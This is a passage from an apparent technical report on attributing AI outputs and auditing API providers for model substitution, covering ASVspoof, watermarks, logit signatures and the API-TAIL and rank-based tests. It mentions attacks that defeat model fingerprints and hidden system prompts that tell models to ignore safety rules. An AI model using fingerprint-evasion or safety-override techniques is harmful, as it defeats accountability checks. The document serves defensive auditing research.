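| Pairs, all classified correctly | Lower limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 12 | 76% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 380 | 99% |

The method correctly rejected both measurable different-family pairs, but with only two pairs, its true rate of correct rejections could be as low as 34%. That would mean a false-match rate of 66%, higher than the 50% of true matches it found, and a "match" would then be slight evidence against a shared family. The holdout results therefore can't establish that a match is evidence for a shared family, though the development results make such a high false-match rate unlikely.

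The table also shows that the perfect development result was weaker evidence than it looked. Six correct answers out of six would be compatible with a true accuracy of 61% even if the threshold had not been fitted to the same data.

These intervals assume that each pair is drawn independently from the relevant population. Pairs that share a model are not independent, because one unusual model can affect many of them. Bruckner's 27,060 different-model trials, for example, involved only 165 models. Morrison and colleagues therefore ask for enough speakers, not just enough pairs of recordings.

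A confidence interval also applies only to the conditions tested. With 25,000 independent decisions, the interval around the 97% in the card-sorting test would extend only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but we still couldn't use it to estimate accuracy on a threatening call from someone who wasn't in the set.

### A validation set for models

New models appear every month, so a validation set for attribution methods soon starts to go out of date. But new releases also supply test material that could not have influenced methods developed earlier. A developer could freeze a method at the end of May and test it on models released from June to August. Those models could then join the development data, and the next releases would form a new holdout set. A few rounds of this would show how quickly the method loses accuracy on newer models, as Ko and colleagues' classifier did.

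Random splits can't provide this information, and they can also put closely related models on both sides. If the development data include Llama 3.3, a lightly fine-tuned version of it in the holdout set is hardly a new source. Each group of related models should therefore stay on one side of the split. The holdout set still needs groups of related models, because in a real case the output may have come from a model closely related to the suspected one. The set should include the same checkpoint at different providers, successive versions, fine-tuned and distilled models, and unrelated models, with separate results for each kind of pair.

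The test outputs also have to be labeled correctly, so they need to come from sources as trustworthy as those used for the reference samples. The published results should include every attempted comparison, so readers can see how often the method gave no answer.

No general test set will suit every case. If most people who could have written a harmful post use the same five models, a test that gives equal weight to 165 models doesn't represent the relevant population. Morrison and colleagues allow experts to use an existing validation if its population and conditions are close enough to those of the case, and otherwise recommend a new one. For AI models, a new validation is often affordable, since Bruckner's collection of responses cost less than $35. Longer texts would cost more, but an examiner could still generate hundreds of posts from each plausible model, edit them as the questioned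 post appears to have been edited, and test the method on those.

The validation has to cover the models that were available when the questioned output appeared. If some are no longer available and nobody kept suitable samples of their output, the examiner can't test the method on them. The examiner should then narrow the alternative proposition from "any other model" to "one of the other models tested", and tell the investigator which models this leaves out.

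## Forged and disguised outputs

A method can pass validation on honest samples and still fail when someone tries to fool it. Disguise means hiding the true source of an output, as when an operator runs a threatening post through a paraphrasing tool. Impersonation means making an output appear to come from a specific other source. A fraudster might clone a bank customer's voice, and someone who wants to embarrass a developer might tell another model to imitate the style of the developer's model.

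Disguise causes false rejections because the questioned output no longer resembles reference samples from its true source, while impersonation causes false matches. A stricter threshold stops more impersonators but makes disguise easier. A closed-set classifier can also turn disguise into a false match, since it has to name one of the models on its list. Disguise usually leaves a case unsolved, but impersonation can direct suspicion at an innocent party.

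### Why a high score cannot rule out imitation

A good imitator tries to increase the agreement that a similarity score measures. Suppose 60% of same-speaker pairs score in a certain range, along with 0.6% of pairs from two different people and 40% of pairs of a speaker and a good clone of their voice. A score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 100 if the alternative is another person, but only 1.5 if the alternative is a clone. If clones make up 5% of the alternatives, the ratio is 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.006 + 0.05 × 0.4), or about 23.

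An examiner who calibrated the method on honest pairs would report 100. More reference samples would not correct this, because they describe the speaker more precisely but don't show whether the questioned recording is genuine. The 5% figure can't be obtained from the comparison either, because it depends on who had a motive to forge the recording and what tools they had.

In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) tested an ordinary speaker-verification system. Its equal error rate (EER) was 5% when it had to tell real people apart, and much higher when impostors used synthetic or converted speech.

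### Countermeasures and the ASVspoof challenges

Speaker-verification researchers responded by adding a second test, called a countermeasure, which checks for signs that a recording is synthetic, converted or replayed. A caller has to pass both tests. The countermeasure does not require the speaker's identity. Unlike the source-verification methods described earlier, it is not designed to identify the speech generator.

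The ASVspoof challenges let research teams test countermeasures on the same recordings. The series grew out of a conference session in 2013, and the first challenge, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion. The 2019 edition added speech from deep neural networks, and the 2021 edition added the effects of transmission and compression.

For ASVspoof 5, the organizers replaced studio recordings of about 100 people with recordings that nearly 2,000 people had made on their own equipment. Volunteers built the attacks by cloning voices, testing the clones on stand-in verifiers and countermeasures, and adjusting their systems before producing the final recordings. The evaluation contained 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training or development data. Seven added a filter designed to cause errors in the countermeasure, the verifier or both.

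Teams could submit a countermeasure alone or a complete system that also verified the speaker. In the closed condition, they could use only the data the organizers specified. In the open condition, they could also use large speech models already trained on other recordings.

### Measuring the cost of errors

An EER treats both kinds of error as equally important. It also cannot describe a complete system properly, because such a system makes three kinds of error: rejecting the genuine speaker, accepting an ordinary impostor and accepting a spoof. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) combines all three:

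a-DCF = α × P(reject genuine speaker) + (1 − γ) × P(accept ordinary impostor) + γ × P(accept spoof)

The weights α and γ depend on how common each kind of caller is and on the penalty for each error. ASVspoof 5 assumes that 94.05% of callers are genuine, 0.95% are ordinary impostors and 5% use spoofed speech. The penalty is 1 for rejecting a genuine caller and 10 for accepting either kind of impostor. Dividing the expected penalties by the expected penalty for accepting everyone gives α ≈ 1.58 and γ ≈ 0.84.

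Consider a bank that receives 10,000 calls in these proportions. The error rates below are invented.

| Error | Calls at risk | Verifier alone | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine caller rejected | 9,405 | 5%, cost 470 | 9%, cost 846 |
| Ordinary impostor accepted | 95 | 5%, cost 48 | 4%, cost 38 |
| Spoof accepted | 500 | 60%, cost 3,000 | 10%, cost 500 |
| Total cost | | 3,518 | 1,384 |

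Accepting all 10,000 calls would cost 5,950, because 595 of them come from impostors. The a-DCF is 3,518 / 5,950, or 0.59, for the verifier alone, and 0.23 with the countermeasure. The countermeasure almost doubles the number of rejected customers but still reduces the total cost by more than half. For a bank that expected far fewer spoofs, it might increase the total cost instead.

The older tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) also weighs errors by their seriousness and frequency, but it requires separate scores from the verifier and the countermeasure. ASVspoof calculates it with the same verifier for every team, so differences between teams' results come from their countermeasures. The a-DCF needs only one final score per call, so it also works for a single network that makes both judgments. The two measures can rank systems differently. In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the system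 with the lowest t-DCF had the third-lowest a-DCF.

### Results, and the weakness on unfamiliar attacks

In the countermeasure track, the best closed-condition system had an EER of 8.6%, compared with 29.1% for the better of the organizers' two baselines. The best open-condition system reached 2.6%. For complete systems, the lowest a-DCF was 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open condition, compared with 0.69 for the organizers' verifier without a countermeasure. The organizers calculated all these a-DCFs at the most favorable threshold, which they found using the correct answers.

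The countermeasure with the EER of 2.6% accepted every spoof at the threshold set in advance. The threshold was meant for log likelihood ratios, but the team had submitted scores between 0 and 1, all above it. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report on the challenge, shows that converting the scores with a simple formula corrected most of the problem. Another team's calibrated countermeasure had an EER of 3.4% and a Cllr of 0.19.

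Unfamiliar attacks are harder to detect. The organizers tested four of the five best open-condition countermeasures on other collections, including clips of celebrities and politicians from social media. The countermeasures' EERs were 3.3% to 4.3% on recordings from ASVspoof 5 but 10% to 27% on the other collections, with one exception of 6.9%. Older attacks can also be harder to detect than newer ones. In the closed condition, the most difficult attack was MaryTTS, an older kind of program that joins fragments of recorded speech.

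Complete systems also perform worse on data from outside their training collection. The WildSpoof challenge (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*) has one track for building speech generators and another for building verifiers that resist spoofing. One entry (*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, 2026) had an a-DCF, an error measure where lower is better, of 0.04 on the collection that supplied its training data, but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5 and 0.32 on a 2022 collection.

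A challenge from August 2026 shows that systems for detecting fake speech can score well overall and still miss many fakes from a particular generator. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave teams speech from 20 generators for training, then tested their systems on speech from other generators and on replayed recordings. The winner scored 90.7% on a measure that gives equal weight to genuine and fake speech, compared with 76.7% for the best baseline. The top five systems caught nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 72.8% of those from BigVGAN, which was absent from the training data.

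Countermeasures can also reject genuine speech. The five systems correctly accepted between 17% and 80% of the genuine recordings from one collection. Compression can contribute to such errors, because some codecs now use neural networks that leave traces similar to those of speech generators. The ASVspoof organizers therefore think the definition of spoofed speech needs further discussion.

### Defending model comparisons

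A speech countermeasure can work by detecting signs of a machine because the genuine speaker is human. With AI models, both the genuine output and the forgery are machine-made, so a detector of machine-generated output cannot tell them apart. An examiner would have to recognize one model imitating another, or use evidence that an imitator cannot easily reproduce.

Adversaries who adapt to a particular method have defeated many published model fingerprints, including nearly all of the ten tested by Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

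One defense is to make the test questions unpredictable. For each test, the examiner draws new questions at random from a large pool and makes them look like ordinary requests, so that a dishonest service cannot prepare answers or recognize the test. The procedure can be public as long as the random choices stay secret.

For this defense, the examiner needs only ordinary access to the service, but must also put the same new questions to a trusted copy of the advertised model. A match shows that the service behaved like that model during the test, but not what other customers received.

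### Several independent measurements

An examiner can also compare outputs in several ways, for example by word choice, number sequences and token counts. If an imitation has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. But if all the tests respond to the same features, its chance of passing all three could still be close to 20%. Requiring a pass on every test increases false rejections. Three independent tests that each reject 5% of honest services would together reject about 14%.

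Xie and colleagues' results show that combining tests does not always help. In their speech track, the top systems often failed on different recordings, but a majority vote of the best three scored 89.9%, below the winner's 90.7%. The two weaker systems sometimes outvoted the strongest when it was right. In a second track, which also included music, singing and other sounds, a vote of the best three raised the score from 96.1% to 96.6%.

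Each extra measurement may need its own kind of access. Token counts, for instance, are available only if the service reports them. An imitation is less likely when several measurements agree, but it is still possible if the imitator knew all the tests and could practice on them, as the ASVspoof volunteers did on their stand-in systems.

### Preventing false ownership claims

The person making the comparison may be the one who cheats. A developer could falsely claim that a rival's model is a copy, then search for prompts that happen to produce the same answers. If unrelated models agree on 1% of prompts by chance, a developer who tries 1,000 prompts will find about ten agreements.

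To prevent this, the claimant can commit to a short list of prompts and expected answers before the rival model is released. The claimant publishes a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. Later, the claimant reveals the list, and an independent examiner checks it against the hash and runs the prompts on the disputed model. If an unrelated model had an independent 1% chance of matching each of five answers, it would match all five once in ten billion trials. But related models tend to give similar answers, so the examiner should also test the prompts on other models, including close relatives.

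The examiner needs the claimant's cooperation and ordinary access to the disputed model. Nasery and colleagues note that requiring the answer to match the expected words exactly makes false claims less likely, while accepting those words anywhere in the answer makes the test more robust to small changes.

In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew the model after outsiders used its answers to show that it derived from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. A match can support a claim of derivation, but it does not show who took the weights or whether a license allowed it. If the claimant made the commitment after the disputed model's release, the match also does not show which model came first.

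### Keyed watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds to a model's output and can later detect with a secret key. In a common design, before generating each token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves. It then slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half, called "green" tokens. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens.

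Text without the watermark should contain about 50% green tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than 1 in 50,000. If 13 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same, but the probability is about 13%. A watermark is therefore much easier to detect in a blog post than in a short message.

The provider has to add the watermark when the model generates the text, and whoever tests for it needs the key but not the model or the prompt. Anyone who runs an openly released model can usually switch off a watermark that is added by the software rather than built into the weights.

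Finding a watermark is good evidence that software with the watermark's key generated the text, provided the key has remained secret. It does not identify the checkpoint if the provider uses one key for several models. It also does not show who composed the content, because a user can ask a watermarked model to repeat human-written text. The absence of a watermark proves little, since paraphrasing may have removed it.

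### Signatures in token probabilities

Some evidence of source requires no preparation by the provider. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a geometric property of token probabilities. Near the end of its calculation, almost every current language model scales a list of internal numbers to a standard length, which places the list on a high-dimensional sphere. The last layer stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores therefore lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights.

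In two dimensions, a model that stretches a circle by 3 in one direction and 1 in the other can produce only scores that satisfy

(x/3)² + y² = 1

The scores (1.8, 0.8) satisfy the ellipse's equation, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A model that stretched the circle by 2 and 1 could not have produced them, because then 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so scores from one model are extremely unlikely to fall on another's ellipse by chance.

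Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The model that generated the probabilities was always the closest fit, by several orders of magnitude. The method distinguished even the last two checkpoints of Olmo 2 and needed the probabilities from only one generation step.

The known way to forge the signature is to reconstruct the ellipse from many outputs. At September 2025 prices, enough outputs would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. Computing the larger model's ellipse from those outputs would then take thousands of years, by a rough extrapolation. Finlayson and colleagues cannot rule out a faster method, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

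An examiner needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens and the dimensions of the ellipse, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. As of 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave access to these probabilities, and only for a few models. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers could deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied generating it, the third party could check the probabilities the user had saved.

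The signature is in the model's output probabilities, not its text, so it cannot identify the source of an ordinary blog post. It also authenticates each step separately, which means someone could combine genuine probabilities from different conversations into a text the model never wrote. Comparing the probabilities with a record of everything the provider had generated would reveal this, and checking whether each step is consistent with the preceding text might too. Output that lacks a model's signature may still come from the same model family, because even a small update changes the ellipse. Anyone who has the ellipse can forge the signature, so the third party must be trustworthy.

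### Rankings instead of probabilities

A service can also provide a signature without revealing exact probabilities. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) use only the order of the tokens, from most to least probable, as the signature. A model's last layer can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. Even in a toy example with seven tokens and three internal dimensions, only 352 of the 5,040 orders are possible.

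To test a claim that leaked weights belong to a private model, an examiner obtains rankings from the private model's service and calculates whether the leaked last layer could produce them. If it could not, the leaked weights are not the ones the service uses. The test is sensitive to small changes in the weights. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, a small model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete rankings tested.

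The examiner does not always need a complete ranking. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the top 2,481 tokens were enough to exclude the model's instruction-following version. Shortening the rankings can also prevent outsiders from using them to approximate the last layer.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a last layer that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. This is a stronger guarantee than the one for ellipses, but it concerns forging the layer. It is still not known whether someone could forge a single ranking without reconstructing the layer.

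### Hardware and cryptographic attestation

Attestation provides evidence about the computation that produced an output, so the examiner does not have to infer the source from the output's style. In hardware attestation, a secure processor calculates a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a private key installed by the manufacturer. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The examiner then compares the hash with that of the approved model. To connect the result to a particular answer, the processor must also sign the prompt and the answer.

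The provider has to use suitable hardware and let outsiders check the signatures. Someone also has to establish the approved hash, either by calculating it from openly released weights or by inspecting a private model. The result depends on the security of the processor and the honesty of its manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on trust in the processor. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the given prompt, which the user can check without seeing the weights. Finlayson and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system of this kind, as giving much stronger guarantees than their ellipse signature but making the model much more expensive to run.

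Neither kind of attestation shows who sent the prompt or whether someone edited the answer afterwards. A proof also does not show that the committed weights belong to the advertised model unless someone has checked the commitment. An ordinary digital signature is easier to produce, but it shows only that the holder of the signing key issued the answer, not which model produced it. Investigators still need logs and a record of who handled the evidence to connect the answer to an incident.

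### A shared benchmark for models

Model attribution appears to have no equivalent of ASVspoof. Nasery and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field lacked standardized metrics for testing fingerprints against malicious attacks. Their tests measured how often a dishonest host avoided identification and how useful its model remained. These tests cover disguise but not attempts to implicate an innocent model.

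A shared benchmark could adapt the three groups in the a-DCF: outputs from the claimed model, outputs from unrelated models and deliberate imitations. It would also need to include disguised outputs from the claimed model and report a separate error rate for them. As in ASVspoof, independent teams could contribute attacks that the developers of attribution methods would not see in advance. Developers should have to set their thresholds before the evaluation. Otherwise, a method could come first because it separates the groups well, even if it accepts every forgery at the threshold used in practice.

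## Auditing whether a service runs the model it advertises

An auditor checking an AI service has several advantages over an investigator trying to trace a harmful post to a model. The provider has named the model, so the auditor has a specific claim to test. The service is still running, so the auditor can keep querying it. There is often also a trusted reference to compare its outputs with.

The usual suspicion is model substitution, in which a provider charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. The substitute could be an older release, a smaller model, or a copy of the advertised model that has been quantized, meaning its weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. A provider could also use the substitute for only some requests.

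### The audit as a two-sample test

The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the reference, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of replies could have the same source. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the service gives every possible reply with the same probability as the reference. The auditor flags the service if the two samples differ by more than a threshold.

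Two probabilities describe how well the test works:

- false-alarm rate = P(flag | the service matches the reference)
- power = P(flag | the service differs from the reference)

A false alarm is the same error as a false rejection in speaker verification. The auditor sets the threshold to keep the false alarm rate below a limit, often 5%, and then wants as much power as possible. Power depends on the substitute model, the share of requests it answers and the number of replies the auditor collects.

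### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this way of framing an audit. Their test compares replies to the same prompt character by character and measures how often the characters agree. The distance between the two samples is

distance = agreement within the reference sample + agreement within the service's sample − 2 × agreement between the samples

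Suppose two replies from the reference agree at 30% of positions on average, two replies from the service at 36%, and one reply from each at 31%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.04. To test whether chance could explain that distance, the auditor can shuffle the replies into two random groups and recalculate it, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of at least 0.04, chance is an unlikely explanation.

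In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized and watermarked versions of a model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine companies, each advertising one of four Llama models. Meta had released the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies of the models. An honest provider might use either full or 16-bit precision, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including every one that Perplexity ran. Each audit cost less than $1.

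### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider might notice the same unusual prompt arriving ten times and send it to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Their method needs a local copy of the advertised model:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the service and collects one reply to each. The local copy generates 100 replies to each prompt.
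2. The local copy scores every reply. At each position, it orders all the tokens from most to least probable and finds the place of the token that the reply used. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so a predictable reply has a low score.
3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply. If 30 of the 100 do, the rank is 0.30.
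4. The auditor tests whether the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the service runs the advertised model.

A substitute's ranks might cluster near 1, because the advertised model would consider many of its word choices improbable.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over this range. Their test averaged 39% power against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 21% for model equality testing. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with an average power of 86% to 90%.

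A trivial difference in output can make a service appear to have substituted another model. In repeated tests of Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, model equality testing flagged the service every time, while the rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, model equality testing flagged the service only 21% of the time.

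### When only some requests go to a substitute

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much substitution a provider could hide by mixing models. They combined replies from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with those from 8-bit versions of the same models. When the 8-bit versions supplied 20% of the replies, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, which is its false-alarm rate, so the test was no more likely to flag the mixed service than an honest one.

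Power falls so quickly because the expected distance is proportional to π², where π is the fraction of requests the substitute answers. At 20% substitution, the expected distance is 4% of what it would be under full substitution, and at 10% it is 1%.

Simpler checks did not reliably show which model a service was running. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the output of quantized models from that of the originals, but their accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also asked commercial services to choose the most probable token every time, which should make a model's output repeatable. Across 100 prompts, the output never exactly matched that of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they also varied between systems, and a provider can stop reporting them.

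### API-TAIL, step by step

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, instead of comparing averages. Honest providers use different temperatures, system prompts and other settings, often without documenting them, so the null hypothesis is that the service runs the advertised model under some legitimate configuration, rather than one particular one.

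**Standardized surprisal.** The auditor runs each reply through a local copy of the advertised model. As in the log-perplexity test, the auditor compares the reply's total surprise, or surprisal, with the total that the model's own probabilities predict. API-TAIL then divides the difference by its expected spread:

z = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances)

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three possible tokens at every position. In a 30-token reply, it should choose the most likely token about 15 times. If the reply uses that token only six times, it is about 3.3 standard deviations more surprising than expected (z ≈ 3.3).

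**Temperature alignment.** If a provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all the replies will seem too surprising. To correct for this, the auditor recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. A few replies from a substitute model barely change the chosen temperature, so they still stand out. In one test, replacing 10% of the replies moved it only from 0.50 to 0.57.

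**Counting atypical replies.** The auditor counts the replies with a z above 3.

To set the threshold, the auditor generates replies from the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary the temperature, system prompt, precision of the weights and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

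Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They based this judgment on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not be certain that every endpoint was honest. To measure power, they mixed real replies from substitutes with replies from their local copy. The main tests used 200 requests, with the substitute answering about 10% of them:

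| Advertised model and maximum reply length | Atypical replies allowed | Highest false-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | 7 | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | 5 | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | 8 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | 5 | 6.9% | 100% |

The substitute for Qwen was the previous release of the same size, and the substitute for Gemma was a cheaper model from the same family. Doubling the number of requests raised the power to detect the Qwen substitute to 62% with short replies and 93% with long ones. Substitutes from other developers were easier to detect, with power of at least 99% in these conditions.

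Mei and colleagues also adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test to the same set of legitimate configurations. Neither had any power against 10% substitution in the experiments with short replies. The older tests may perform better in their original form, but the result fits the loss of power that Cai and colleagues found.

API-TAIL's power to detect substitution by the previous Qwen release never exceeded 7% when that release came from its developer's own platform and wrote long replies, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect. Power therefore depends on how a provider serves the substitute, which an auditor cannot know in advance.

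The choice of legitimate configurations matters just as much. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of these configurations, the false-alarm rate on short replies from the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. An auditor who overlooked this setting could have wrongly accused the developer of not serving its own model.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

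API-TAIL and the rank-based test need the advertised model's weights, so an auditor cannot use them on a reseller of GPT or Claude models. Fang and colleagues' May 2026 method needs only the developer's official service as a reference. It uses obscure factual questions at the limit of what the reference model can answer.

Common facts don't help tell models apart because most models know them, and the reference model itself answers inconsistently about facts that are too obscure. On questions at the boundary between the two, four reference models repeated their earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and any answer within 3 °C of the reference model's counts as a match, even if it is wrong.

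Fang and colleagues base each model's threshold on how often it contradicts itself. GPT-5.4's rate was 1.6%, but they measured it on only 317 questions, so the true rate could be higher. They therefore used the upper 99% confidence bound, about 4%. The audit flags a service if a model with that rate would produce at least as many contradictions as the service did less than 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the threshold is about 20 contradictions.

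Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class as the advertised one or in a cheaper class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, or in 28 more in September 2026, which included GPT-6 Astra. These 44 results are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 8%, and many of the models appeared in both sets. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67, excluding the cost of collecting the reference answers.

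Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations that reused stored replies, two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of detecting it when a budget model answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. A substitute of the same class as the advertised model had to answer 22% to 55% of requests to be detected as reliably.

The method also doesn't detect some changes that a customer might care about. It flagged none of nine quantized services, although a more sensitive comparison of individual answers found differences in several of them, so passing this audit doesn't show that a provider uses full-precision weights.

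Fang and colleagues then audited relay services, which resell access to other companies' models. They tested 28 endpoints and flagged seven, which were spread across six platforms. Six of the seven flagged endpoints advertised Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low price and a higher one. The audit flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. This pattern is consistent with some platforms cutting costs by serving cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would require independent evidence.

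### Shadow APIs in published research

Substitution can also distort research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell leading models, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. If a service runs a different model than it advertises, a paper may report results for a model that its authors never tested.

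Zhang and colleagues audited eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight queries, along with model equality testing and several benchmarks. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) to a different model. It matched another three to the right model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official service. Model equality testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

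LLMmap and model equality testing were checked against three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones built for the test. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. The corresponding rates for model equality testing were 4.7% and 18.7%.

The 11 failures among the 24 endpoints justify distrusting these services, but they do not establish that 11 endpoints ran the wrong model. If LLMmap's false-alarm rate were 3%, it would flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, and 11 failures would be strong evidence of widespread substitution. But the rate could be much higher if the services add their own system prompts. Fang and colleagues measured 19 false alarms in 30 trials under varied prompts and settings, and at that rate LLMmap would flag about 15 of 24 honest endpoints.

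The benchmarks provide evidence independent of LLMmap. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's service, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Yet LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the right model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. A service can therefore pass an identity test and still give customers much worse answers.

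### What a flag supports

A flag is evidence that the service's replies to those prompts, at that time, differed from the reference's by more than the test allows for. The strength of this evidence depends on the test's power and false-alarm rate. For API-TAIL with short Qwen replies, power was 33%, and the developer's own endpoint had the highest false-alarm rate, 3.5%. If the audited service has the same false-alarm rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 33/3.5, or about 9, in favor of 10% substitution. An auditor who initially thought there was a 10% chance of such substitution should raise this to about 51%. With a more typical false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probability would rise to about 97%.

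A pass is much weaker evidence in this case. It would lower the auditor's estimated probability of substitution only from 10% to about 7%, because the test misses two-thirds of such substitutions. With long Gemma replies, where the test's power was close to 100%, a pass would be strong evidence against 10% substitution by the model tested.

A flag does not show that the provider substituted another model, or identify which one. In 2024, replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But they were also less varied than the reference replies, so a lower temperature could have contributed to the difference.

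Identifying the substitute requires a separate comparison with candidate models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a method that first tests whether the service's replies differ from those of the advertised model. If they do, it estimates which candidate model, or which mixture of a candidate and the advertised model, best explains the replies. Like any closed-set method, this second step can't identify a model that isn't among the candidates.

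In the shadow API study, two services sold a model as GPT-5 that LLMmap identified as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model as weak as GLM-4-9B would probably have scored far lower, so LLMmap may well have named the wrong substitute.

A flag also does not prove fraud, because proving fraud requires evidence of what the provider knew and intended. A reseller could unknowingly pass on a substitution made by its own supplier. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold as one model matches another, but they state that this does not establish the operator's intent.

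### Innocent causes to exclude

The software that runs a model can change its behavior. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only this software and kept the weights, prompts and sampling settings the same. Benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 percentage points. Some programs also require converting the weights to a different file format. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) treats this conversion as part of the effect of choosing Ollama, a popular program for running models.

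Hidden system prompts are another common cause. When API-TAIL audited a Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, it flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. For this reason, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to use rather than the text it writes. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

A provider can also change what customers receive without touching the model's files. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes routing rules that send some traffic to another version. Cai and colleagues add that a provider might divert requests when the advertised model is overloaded. This is still substitution if the provider does not disclose it, but the motive may not be to save money.

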